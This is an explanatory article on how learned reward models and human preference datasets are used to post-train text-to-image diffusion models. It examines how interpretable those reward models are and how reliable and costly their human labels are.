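# Interpretability of learned reward models in text-to-image alignment

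## How image generators are trained on people's preferences

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures what pictures look like and which words go with them. In post-training, developers adjust it to produce pictures people like. Much of post-training relies on a reward model, a second network that has learned from human choices to score an image for a prompt. It replaces human judges where they would be too slow or too expensive. It usually outputs a scalar reward, which is a single number with no breakdown into reasons. Interpretability here means finding out where that number came from and how it affects the generator.

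### From noise to a picture

Most generators in this literature are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Training a diffusion model starts with damage. Take a picture $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture $x_t$. At a small $t$ the image is nearly intact, and at the largest $t$ only noise remains. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction.

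To generate an image, the sampler works in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image and the sampler removes a little of that estimated noise, typically over a few dozen steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. Many systems, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, which saves a great deal of computation.

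The prompt influences every denoising step, and developers can strengthen its influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, they blank out a fraction of the captions, typically a tenth, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. At generation time, they combine the two outputs, with weight $\omega$ on the prompted one and $1-\omega$ on the unprompted one. With $\omega = 3$, the sampler takes three times the prompted output and subtracts twice the unprompted one, which exaggerates the prompt's effect.

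Flow-matching models use a simpler mixture of the picture $x_0$ and noise $x_1$, $(1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network predicts the straight direction from picture to noise. They need fewer steps. They are also deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture, which complicates reinforcement learning.

### What pretraining leaves undone

The squared-error loss measures only how accurately the model predicts noise in images like those in the training set, given similar captions. It has no term for the number of objects, the shape of a hand or whether the picture looks good.

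In *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues list problems with generated images: wrong numbers and attributes of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content. They blame the pretraining data, which is noisy and does not resemble the prompts that users write. Captions are a large part of the noise. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) points out that many captions describe only part of the image or describe it wrongly. In its experiments, both the completeness and the correctness of captions mattered for prompt following, but correctness mattered more.

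The unevenness shows on GenEval, a benchmark that runs an object detector over generated images to check simple compositional prompts. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compiles results in which SDXL, a widely used open model, drew a single requested object 98% of the time, but got the count right only 39% of the time and the relative position of two objects right 15% of the time.

Dull images are a separate problem, and more data of the same kind does not seem to fix them. Meta trained *Emu* (2023) on 1.1 billion image-text pairs and still needed a second round of training on a few thousand very carefully chosen pictures. People then preferred its images to SDXL's for visual appeal 68.4% of the time on one set of prompts and 71.3% on another. Hand-picking works, but a few thousand beautiful pictures include no bad examples and don't show which faults people mind most.

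### Preference pairs

The usual approach is to show people the generator's images and ask which they like better. A preference pair consists of two images for the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one.

Xu and colleagues took prompts from real users, with four to nine images for each. Annotators rated every image on how well it matched the prompt, on fidelity and on harmlessness, and then ranked the images from best to worst. A ranking of $k$ images without ties yields $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so nine images give 36. After two months they had collected 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

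The annotators rated match, fidelity and harm separately, but the reward model was trained only on the order of the images, which leaves out the reasons for the ranking. The order alone is ambiguous. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that the two images in an ordinary pair often differ at once in style, in visual flaws and in whether they show what the prompt asked for. A network can rank most such pairs correctly by learning which picture is prettier.

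### Fitting a reward model

Xu and colleagues began with a network that already related images to text, merged its image features with its text features, and put a small layer on top that outputs one number. Write $r(c, x)$ for the number that image $x$ gets under prompt $c$. To learn from pairs, the developer needs a rule that links two scores to a human choice. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the difference of their scores:

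$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_1) - r(c,x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Suppose the first image scores 1.4 and the second 0.6. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 1/(1+0.449) \approx 0.69$, so the model gives the first image a 69% chance of being preferred. Equal scores would give each image a 50% chance.

Training then raises the probability of the choices people actually made. With $x^w$ for the winner and $x^l$ for the loser of each pair, the loss is

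$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs. If the annotator did pick the first image, this pair contributes $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the annotator picked the second, it contributes $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. The correction to the score gap is proportional to the error in the probability, so the surprising choice pulls more than twice as hard (0.69 against 0.31).

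Under this formula, scores of 101.4 and 100.6 would give the same 69%, so the zero point is arbitrary. It can also differ from prompt to prompt, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So if one image scores 1.4 under its prompt and another scores 0.6 under a different prompt, the loss doesn't guarantee that the first is the better picture.

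The 69% is also ambiguous. A 69% win rate can come from a hundred people who each slightly prefer the first image and choose it about 69% of the time, or from 69 who strongly prefer it and 31 who strongly prefer the other. Minimizing the loss matches the model's win probabilities to the win rates in the data, as Lai and colleagues explain, so the score gap is 0.8 in both cases. Single scores also cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B for its colours, B to C for its composition and C to A for showing the number of dogs the prompt asked for.

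### Four uses of a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-$n$ selection. Xu and colleagues picked the top image out of 64 and got visibly better pictures. This method leaves the generator unchanged, but the user's machine has to generate 63 images that are then discarded.

A developer can instead change the generator by following the reward's gradient. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that a neural reward model is differentiable, unlike a person's preference, so one can compute how each weight of the generator should change to raise the score. Xu and colleagues call their version reward feedback learning, or ReFL. They run most of the denoising normally, stop at a random late step, predict the finished image directly from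 there, score it and send the gradient back through that one step. They stop late because, in a 40-step run, scores were uniformly low for predictions made in the first 15 steps and distinguished good images from bad only after about step 30. They also keep some of the original pretraining loss to stop the generator from overfitting to the score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) sends the gradient back through the whole sampling procedure, or through a truncated part of it to save computation.

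Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the reward at all, so the score may come from anything, including an object counter. Earlier work had already treated denoising as a sequence of decisions: *SAIL* (2026) sums up one such method, DDPO, as applying policy gradients to black-box rewards. Flow-GRPO brought a group-based form of this to flow-matching models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ images, the reward scores them, and each image gets an advantage relative to its own group:

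$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Four images with scores 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.59, which gives advantages of about 1.52, 0.17, −0.51 and −1.18. The update makes the denoising steps that led to the first image more likely and those that led to the last less likely. A clipping rule limits how much changing a step's probability can improve the training objective in one update, and a penalty grows as the generator moves away from its pretrained version. The scores' arbitrary zero point does not affect the advantages, because subtracting the group mean removes it. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same loop as the general method for flow models.

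The method needs random variation along the denoising path to identify which steps to encourage, and deterministic sampling doesn't provide it. Liu and colleagues added noise to each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of pictures at every timestep. They also found that 10 denoising steps were enough for the training samples, compared with 40 in normal use. The generator they trained, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, and its accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59% to 92%. The reward for the GenEval result was the benchmark's own checking procedure, applied to separate prompts, so the gain shows how well the method optimizes for a target that developers can write down as a rule. When the target is a learned score instead, a generator can raise the score while its pictures get worse, which is called reward hacking.

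The remaining use of a score is indirect, to select or weight the data on which a generator trains. For *Dimba* (2024), the developers filtered crawled images with a learned aesthetic scorer, then kept 600,000 high-scoring, high-resolution ones for a final round of tuning. Xu and colleagues thought that such methods bring only mild improvement. They also pose a problem for transparency, because whatever preferences the scorer learned affect the choice of pictures, but the finished generator contains no record of them.

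Developers also mix rewards. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) starts from two strong recent generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. Its first stage combines a preference reward with separate rewards for following the prompt and satisfying constraints, and a later stage averages the weights of the best versions.

### Training on pairs without a separate reward model

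Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because every update needs new images from the current generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised for language models, avoids both this sampling and the reward model.

Start from the goal that reinforcement learning pursues, high reward without straying far from a fixed reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the pretrained generator:

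$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new generator's distribution of images has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

An image's new probability is its probability under the old generator multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, a reward advantage of 0.8 multiplies an image's odds against its rival by about 2.2. The rescaling factor $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible image, which nobody can compute.

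Now turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The last term is impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so substituting this expression into the preference loss cancels the term. The resulting loss is a function of the generator's own probabilities, and a developer can minimize it on a fixed set of preference pairs.

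Diffusion models add one more obstacle, since the probability of a finished image would require a sum over all the denoising paths that could have led to it. Wallace and colleagues got round this in 2024 with Diffusion-DPO. Lai and colleagues go through the steps. The reward attaches to the whole path instead of the final image; the path breaks up into single steps; an inequality (Jensen's) replaces the exact loss with an upper bound that needs only one randomly chosen timestep per pair; and at one timestep the log-probability ratio reduces to a difference of squared noise errors. Training also noises the two images directly instead of reconstructing real denoising paths, a further approximation. In the form that Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *InstructEngine*, use, the loss is

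$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)\,\big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l\big)\Big)$$

$$\Delta_w = \lVert \epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c) \rVert^2$$

and $\Delta_l$ is the same expression for the losing image. The symbols are these:

- $x_t^w$ and $x_t^l$ are the winning and losing images after mixing with noise $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$ at timestep $t$.
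- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise guess of the generator in training, and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ that of the frozen reference model.
- $\Delta_w$ is therefore negative when the new generator denoises the winner better than the old one did.
- $T$ is the total number of timesteps, and $\beta$ is the price of drifting, as before.
- $\lambda_t = \alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ is the ratio of picture to noise at timestep $t$, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight that depends on it, in practice often a constant.
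- $\sigma$ without a subscript is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pairs, timesteps and noise.

At the start the two networks are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that after some training the error on the winner has fallen by 0.02 and the error on the loser has risen by 0.01. Then $\Delta_w - \Delta_l = -0.03$. If the factors in front multiply to 20 (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic), the model assigns the human choice a probability of $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so a generator whose error rose by 0.01 on the winner and by 0.04 on the loser would have the same loss.

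DPO trains the generator without a separate reward model, but the generator still contains an implicit reward. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, define this reward as the generator's improvement in denoising error over the reference model, averaged over timesteps and noise. Anyone who has both the generator and the reference model can compute it for any picture. Rafailov and colleagues proved for the original DPO method that, under mild assumptions, a reward of this implicit form can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model. Dropping the separate model therefore does not reduce what training can learn from the preference pairs, including shortcuts, but it does prevent developers from testing a scorer before it affects the generator. Lu and colleagues object that reward model scores lack interpretability, and this applies at least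 as well to the implicit reward, since most developers will never compute it.

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, point out that the method relies on a fixed set of image pairs with limited variety. Wang and colleagues object that labeling one image the winner and the other the loser discards how much better the winner is, along with all the other candidates for the same prompt. They instead score the whole group with a pretrained reward model, so their approach again needs a separate model.

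### Three degrees of transparency

People use "interpretable" for several different properties of a reward, and a single image can illustrate the differences. For example, the prompt might be "four red apples on a wooden table", and the generated image might show three red apples in lovely evening light.

A reward has **stated criteria** if one can read what it is meant to measure. PickScore, a reward model that Liu and colleagues used, meets this condition. They describe it as an overall score that covers several criteria, such as match with the prompt and visual quality. Someone who knows this and sees the apple picture's score still cannot tell whether the missing apple lowered it, or whether the light made up for the omission.

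A **traceable score** is one that a person can recompute from named parts. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues used the rule $r = 1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects found in the image and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt. An image with three apples instead of four scores $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$, and its lighting is not part of the formula. However, a person can't trace the count in the same way, because it comes from an object detector, which is itself a neural network. If the detector mistook a shadow for a fourth apple, the reward would be a perfect 1, and recomputing it would not reveal the error.

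A **faithful explanation** gives the reasons that actually produced the score. For example, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) acting as the judge might return 0.75 and the sentence "one apple is missing". The sentence is true of the picture, but the score may have come from something else, such as the dim light. One can test this by painting in a fourth apple, changing nothing else, and checking whether the score rises, then brightening the scene and checking whether the score stays the same. An explanation can also be faithful but false. If the counting rule's detector overlooks an apple, "only three apples found" faithfully explains the score even though the picture contains more than three.

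The gap between the first degree and the third occurs in practice. Su and colleagues tested whether reward models scored a correct description of an image above an incorrect description of the same image. On one set of counting questions, four widely used reward models, including PickScore, were right 53% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same four were right 63% to 83% of the time on another counting test, so their scores do reflect number to some extent. Still, a stated criterion of "match with the prompt" gives little assurance that a missing apple will lower the score.

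Which degree of interpretability is enough depends on who needs it. Developers looking for a fault mainly need traceable scores, so that when the reward rises during training but the pictures get worse, they can see which part of the score rose. *Lens* (2026) makes a similar case for training on explicit, structured criteria. Auditors, who check a company's account of what it trained for, should want more, because a list of criteria is easy to publish and doesn't show whether the score follows it. They need to be able to recompute scores and run tests like the one with the fourth apple, which requires access to the scorer itself. Most users never see a reward. Stated criteria would help them understand why a generator favours glossy pictures, and a faithful explanation would be useful when a best-of-$n$ filter has discarded the picture they wanted.

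## What human comparisons cost and how far people agree

Each preference label records one person's choice, and the large datasets differ in who made the choices, what instructions they had and whether anyone paid them. Xu and colleagues bought the labels for ImageReward from a professional annotation company. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, used a web application that generated images for anyone willing to say which ones they preferred, and hired no annotators. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, used 57 contractors to produce HPDv2. Ma, Shui and colleagues introduced its successor, HPDv3, in *HPSv3* (2025), and had at least nine people judge each pair labelled specifically for that dataset. The largest collection belongs to Arena, a company that ranks generators on a public leaderboard using votes from people who compare two images without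 knowing which generator made them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses about 5 million of those votes.

| Dataset | Judges | People per pair | Comparisons | Published pay and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotation company's staff | 1, plus an inspector | 136,892 | "Legal market prices", no figure; 2 months |
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 web users | 1 | 583,747 | Unpaid |
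| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | 1 in training set, 10 in test set | 798,090 | 20 yuan an hour, 25 for checkers; 15 March to 3 June 2023 |
| HPDv3 | Crowdsourced annotators, plus Midjourney users | 9 to 19; the user's own choice for Midjourney images | 1.17 million | No figures in the main text |
| Arena votes | Leaderboard users | Not stated | About 5 million | No price; votes from 16 April 2025 to 7 June 2026 |

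The Pick-a-Pic row describes the training set that Kirstain and colleagues used in their experiments. The dataset kept growing, and *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts in the second version of Pick-a-Pic.

### The price of a comparison

HPDv2 has the most definite price, though the record is inconsistent. Wu and colleagues give the hourly wages in a checklist at the end of their paper, but write in the HPDv2 datasheet that the annotators prefer not to disclose their pay. They give no total, but the dates allow a rough ceiling. If all 50 labelers and 7 checkers had worked eight hours on each of the 81 days, their wages would have come to about 761,000 yuan, or a little under one yuan per comparison (about 14 US cents at the time). Actual wages were probably well below this, since 22 of the 57 worked part-time. The estimate also excludes the images, the software and the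 researchers' time.

Ranking images makes comparisons cheaper to collect. The 645,090 comparisons in HPDv2's training set come from only 107,515 rankings of four images, each made by one person. But the six comparisons from a ranking are not independent. If a labeler mistakenly ranks the best image last, three of the six are wrong. Rankings also can't represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

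Ma and colleagues collected nine to nineteen judgments for each label, where HPDv2's training set has one. They thank a crowdsourcing firm for supplying the annotators, but their main text gives no wage, headcount or working time. Xu and colleagues report that they spent months designing the labeling process before any labeling began, and about a ninth of the 10,000 prompts they selected had no valid annotations in the end.

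Volunteers are unpaid, but a developer who relies on them has less control over the prompts they write. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts occur more than 50 times each, and that these prompts account for 34.9% of its examples. Kirstain and colleagues compensate by giving examples with more common prompts less weight in training. The main text of the Arena paper refers readers to an appendix for details of the vote records, but that appendix covers the format of the training examples and the optimizer settings instead.

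### What the judges were asked

Besides rating and ranking the images, ImageReward's annotators ticked boxes for specific faults. They marked a problem with bodies, such as malformed limbs, in about 21% of images. For the ranking, they dragged the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images to a slot. Written rules covered difficult cases. For example, if one image matched the prompt better but was more toxic, annotators had to rank the less toxic image higher.

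HPDv2's written rules generally put an image's looks ahead of how well it follows the prompt. Wu and colleagues told labelers to rank an image with greater appeal and fidelity above one that followed the prompt better, and to rank a badly distorted or blurred image lower even if it followed the prompt better. Labelers were to rely on the prompt when the two images were about equally attractive. In one example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guidance ranks a clean picture in which the horns have come out as elf ears above a blurred one with serious structural faults.

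HPDv2's instructions let labelers prefer a more beautiful image over one that matches the prompt better. If a user asks for four apples, a beautiful picture of three may rightly beat an ugly picture of four. A reward model trained on HPDv2 that prefers the picture of three may therefore have learned its labelers' instructions correctly. Those instructions state the criteria for the labels, and an auditor can read them in a few minutes.

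Pick-a-Pic has no written criteria for judging images, because its users judged them for their own purposes. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and repeated this until the user changed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing four images, or two without the option of a tie, but two images with ties gave the best engagement and the best agreement between raters. Users knew what they wanted from their prompts, which hired annotators cannot know, but nobody else can look up the criteria they used.

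HPDv3 falls somewhere between these. Its annotators chose by aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and the main text gives no rule for when these criteria conflict. The Midjourney part of the dataset uses choices that people made on that company's Discord server, without instructions from the researchers.

The quality checks also differ. For ImageReward, candidates studied the guidelines and took a test, and those who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators were not hired. Inspectors then checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones. Wu and colleagues hired 61% of candidates after testing them on 300 groups of images, and checkers reviewed at least a tenth of the tasks. For HPDv3, twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, and every prospective annotator had to match them on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Kirstain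 and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord login, capped the number of interactions per user, and banned people who ran several copies of the application at once or judged implausibly fast. The Arena developers removed "careless voters" before training, but the main text doesn't explain how they identified them.

### How often people agree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, as did an annotator and a researcher. Two researchers agreed only 71.2% of the time, even though they had written the rules. Random choice would give 50% agreement.

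They also report that an individual annotator agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time. This figure is best set aside because it is hard to reconcile with the 65.3% agreement between individuals. On average, an annotator should agree with the majority at least as often as with another annotator chosen at random. Wu and colleagues reprint the 53.9% in their own comparison without comment.

Agreement was much higher on HPDv2's test set, where two people agreed 78.1% of the time and one person agreed with the average ranking 85.0% of the time. The breakdown by generator suggests that this is due to the choice of image pairs rather than the hiring test or clearer instructions. When one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker system, people agreed 93.1% of the time. When the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, they agreed 65.2% of the time,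 almost exactly the figure for ImageReward, whose images all come from Stable Diffusion. The overall 78.1% therefore depends heavily on how many pairs in the test set match a strong generator against a weak one. A dataset built from several equally good generators would probably show lower agreement, even if its annotators were just as careful.

People agree to a similar degree when they compare whole sets of images. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators judged each pair of sets. Their agreement on which set was better, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.56 and 0.62 for two collections of photo captions and 0.41 for a third collection of prompts. For a two-way choice in which each side wins equally often, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, which puts HPDv2 at about 0.56 and ImageReward at about 0.31.

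Pick-a-Pic has one judge per pair, so Kirstain and colleagues measured how well outsiders could guess the choice of the person who wrote the prompt, instead of how often judges agree. The outsiders, whom they call experts, were their own friends and colleagues. A guess earns half a point when either it or the true answer is a tie, and random guessing scores 56.8%. The outsiders scored 68.0%, so they often could not tell which image the user preferred. PickScore, which was trained on this dataset, scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but they add that the human baseline is a person who knows nothing of the user's idea or motives.

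Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3, against 59.9% for HPDv2, and conclude that their annotations are more reliable. They do not define convergence in the main text. It can't be plain agreement between two people, since that was 78.1% on HPDv2's test set. The improvement may be real, but without a definition nobody can compare these percentages with the other figures here. The main text of the Arena paper has no figure for agreement between voters.

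### What disagreement does to an accuracy figure

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it picks the same image as a human label. Disagreement between people limits how high that number can go, and the limit is easy to work out. Let $m$ be the share of people who side with the majority on some pair. Two people picked at random agree if both side with the majority or both go against it:

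$$A = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

If $m = 0.8$, then $A = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, so two people agree in 68% of cases. Even a scorer that always picked the majority's preference would at best match a single person's label 80% of the time, and the other 20% would look like errors.

There are thus two human benchmarks, 68% and 80% in this example, and confusing them makes a reward model look better than it is. A model with 72% accuracy would "beat humans" because it predicts one person's label better than another person does, but it would be well short of the 80% that a perfect predictor of the majority could achieve. Wu and colleagues report both benchmarks for HPDv2. Their model's accuracy of 83.3% falls between the 78.1% for a single person and the 85.0% for a person compared with the average.

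Real pairs vary in difficulty, which changes the formula slightly. Averaged over many pairs, with $\bar m$ for the mean of $m$, it becomes

$$\bar A = \bar m^2 + (1-\bar m)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

where the last term is twice the variance of $m$ from pair to pair. On HPDv2, an $\bar m$ of 0.85 with no variation would give 74.5% agreement. The observed figure is 78.1%, and the gap implies that $m$ typically strays about 13 percentage points from its mean. This is only approximate, because Wu and colleagues compared each person with an average ranking of ten people rather than with a majority vote on each pair. Still, it fits the breakdown by generator, where some contests are nearly unanimous and others close to even.

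Working backwards gives a ceiling for datasets that publish only agreement between individuals. Solving the first formula for $m$ yields

$$m = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

and variation between pairs can only pull the average below this value. With ImageReward's 65.3%, the ceiling is about 78%. Xu and colleagues' model reached 65.1% on its own test set, which is very close to the rate at which annotators matched each other and far from the ceiling. Even this comparison flatters the model a little, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more than most with the researchers. Labels from such annotators are probably more predictable.

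The ceiling also limits what a developer can learn from a reward model's mistakes. If the model ranks the apple picture above its rival, but the only annotator who labeled the pair preferred the rival, the developer can't tell whether the model misjudged the pictures or the annotator held a minority view.

### Carelessness, close calls and taste

A voter may disagree with the majority because they were not paying attention or because the two pictures seemed about equally good. In either case the label is a kind of error, since it records a preference the voter did not really have. But a voter may also like a different sort of picture, and a developer who treats that label as noise is discarding an accurate record of the voter's opinion.

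Asking the same person about the same pair again would separate these cases. A careless voter contradicts earlier answers on easy and hard pairs alike, while an attentive one does so mainly on close calls. Someone with unusual taste gives the same unusual answer twice. This check requires a record of who cast which vote. Wu and colleagues did not track which annotator made which choice, and they concede that in most cases it is hard to tell noise from a difference in aesthetic standards. Pick-a-Pic keeps an anonymous identifier for each user, so one can at least see whether a person's choices form a pattern. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to fit rewards to the 631 users with the most comparisons, and tests them on 50 held-out choices from each.

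Most quality checks measure agreement between annotators, which is a poor way to find careless ones. If a fifth of annotators reliably prefer flat, painterly images to glossy ones, they will never side with the majority on pairs where this difference decides the choice, while someone who clicks at random will side with the majority half the time. A filter that removes the annotators with the lowest agreement on these pairs would remove that fifth first and keep the random clicker.

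HPDv3's entry test has a milder form of the same problem. Ma and colleagues report that the twenty artists "converged" at a rate of 80%. If that means that an artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, an annotator who agreed with the majority just as often would have only about a 63% chance of passing, which requires at least 16 matches out of 20. Someone who sided with the artists' majority 70% of the time, perhaps from carelessness or different taste, would pass about 24% of the time. The test does exclude people who aren't paying attention, but it also favors people whose taste resembles the artists'.

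The other datasets used a few better methods. Wu and colleagues could still hire a labeler who did badly on the test if that person could explain their choices, which is a direct way to tell taste from inattention. Kirstain and colleagues looked at behaviour such as voting speed, and a person with unusual taste has no reason to vote unusually fast. They also let people record a close call as a tie, whereas HPDv2 forces a binary choice.

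A reward model trained on "human preference" predicts the preferences of people like its annotators, judging under the rules they were given. Of HPDv2's 57 contractors, 37 were aged 25 to 35, and 95.8% of ImageReward's annotators had at least a college education. Xu and colleagues accept that a single reward model can't represent the variety of human taste, and suggest training several.

### Filtering and softening the labels

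When several people judge each pair, a developer can filter out doubtful labels by keeping only the pairs on which the judges agreed. Ma and colleagues did this for HPDv3, but they describe the threshold as 90% agreement in one place and as a confidence above 95% in another. If the 95% refers to the share of annotators who chose the same image, a pair with nineteen judges would need a unanimous vote, because a single dissenter lowers the share to 94.7%.

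Keeping only the pairs on which all judges agree removes many mistakes, but it also removes nearly all pairs on which people hold different views. If 80% of the population prefers the same image in a pair, nine independent judges would be unanimous only about 13% of the time. With a 95% majority, they would be unanimous about 63% of the time. The remaining data therefore consist mostly of easy choices. A reward model trained on them has cleaner labels but few examples of images that divide people, so its scores may overstate how much people agree.

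Adding judges also helps less on closely split pairs, where a single label is least reliable. On the pair with an 80% majority, one judge picks the popular image 80% of the time, the majority of three judges about 90%, and the majority of nine about 98%. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, nine judges raise the figure only from 60% to 73%. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between nine labels on one pair and single labels on nine pairs. For training, single labels are a reasonable choice because the errors partly cancel out over many pairs. For a test set, repeated labels are worth paying for because $m$ can't be estimated without them. HPDv2 divides its budget this way, with one ranking per group for training and ten for testing.

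A developer can keep doubtful labels and make training less sensitive to them. Kirstain and colleagues keep ties and train the model to give each tied image a 50% chance of winning, which pulls the two scores together. Ma and colleagues have the network output a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. The predicted chance of winning is then the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the possible scores. If each score has a spread (standard deviation) of 1, a gap of 0.8 between the means gives the first image about a 65% chance, compared with 69% for exact scores. A surprising label then adds less to the training loss, which reduces the pressure to distort the scores to fit it.

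Ma and colleagues compared this loss with the ordinary one on the same network. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, from 66.1% to 66.8% on ImageReward's, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3's and from 85.3% to 85.4% on HPDv2's. Only the first gain is large enough to notice, and they report a single figure for each version, with no repeated runs. The method is also useful to people reading the scores, because a wide spread indicates that the model's score for an image is uncertain. The spread doesn't reveal the cause, since a picture that half the public loves and one that careless voters labelled at random could end up with the same spread.

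### What more votes buy

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on subsets of their own data. Its accuracy was 63.1% with labels from about 1,000 prompts, 63.2% with 2,000, 64.7% with 4,000 and 65.1% with 8,000. Eight times as much annotation raised accuracy by two percentage points, leaving it still some way below the ceiling.

The Arena votes allow a similar test on a much larger scale, and with a more useful outcome measure. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the developers took reward models that had seen different numbers of votes, trained the generator FLUX.2 [dev] against each of them with otherwise identical settings, and compared the results with the original generator:

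| Votes seen by the reward model | Comparisons won against the original generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The percentages rise with each increase in votes, which the developers call consistent gains from scaling, but the gains are very uneven. The first tenfold increase adds 7 points, the next fivefold increase adds 0.4, and the last elevenfold increase adds about 3. Each percentage is based on 1,000 prompts, which by itself leaves a margin of roughly 3 points either way, and all results come from a single random seed. The table supports the claim that 10,000 votes were too few for this procedure, but it is much weaker evidence that going from 100,000 to 5.6 million was worthwhile.

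Even the first step is hard to interpret, because three of the four reward models are intermediate checkpoints from the single training run that went on to use all the votes. Each update used about 1,000 pairs, so the 10,000-vote checkpoint had received only about ten updates. It may have performed poorly more because training stopped so early than because 10,000 votes are too few. Someone with only that many votes would train on them several times and adjust the settings to suit.

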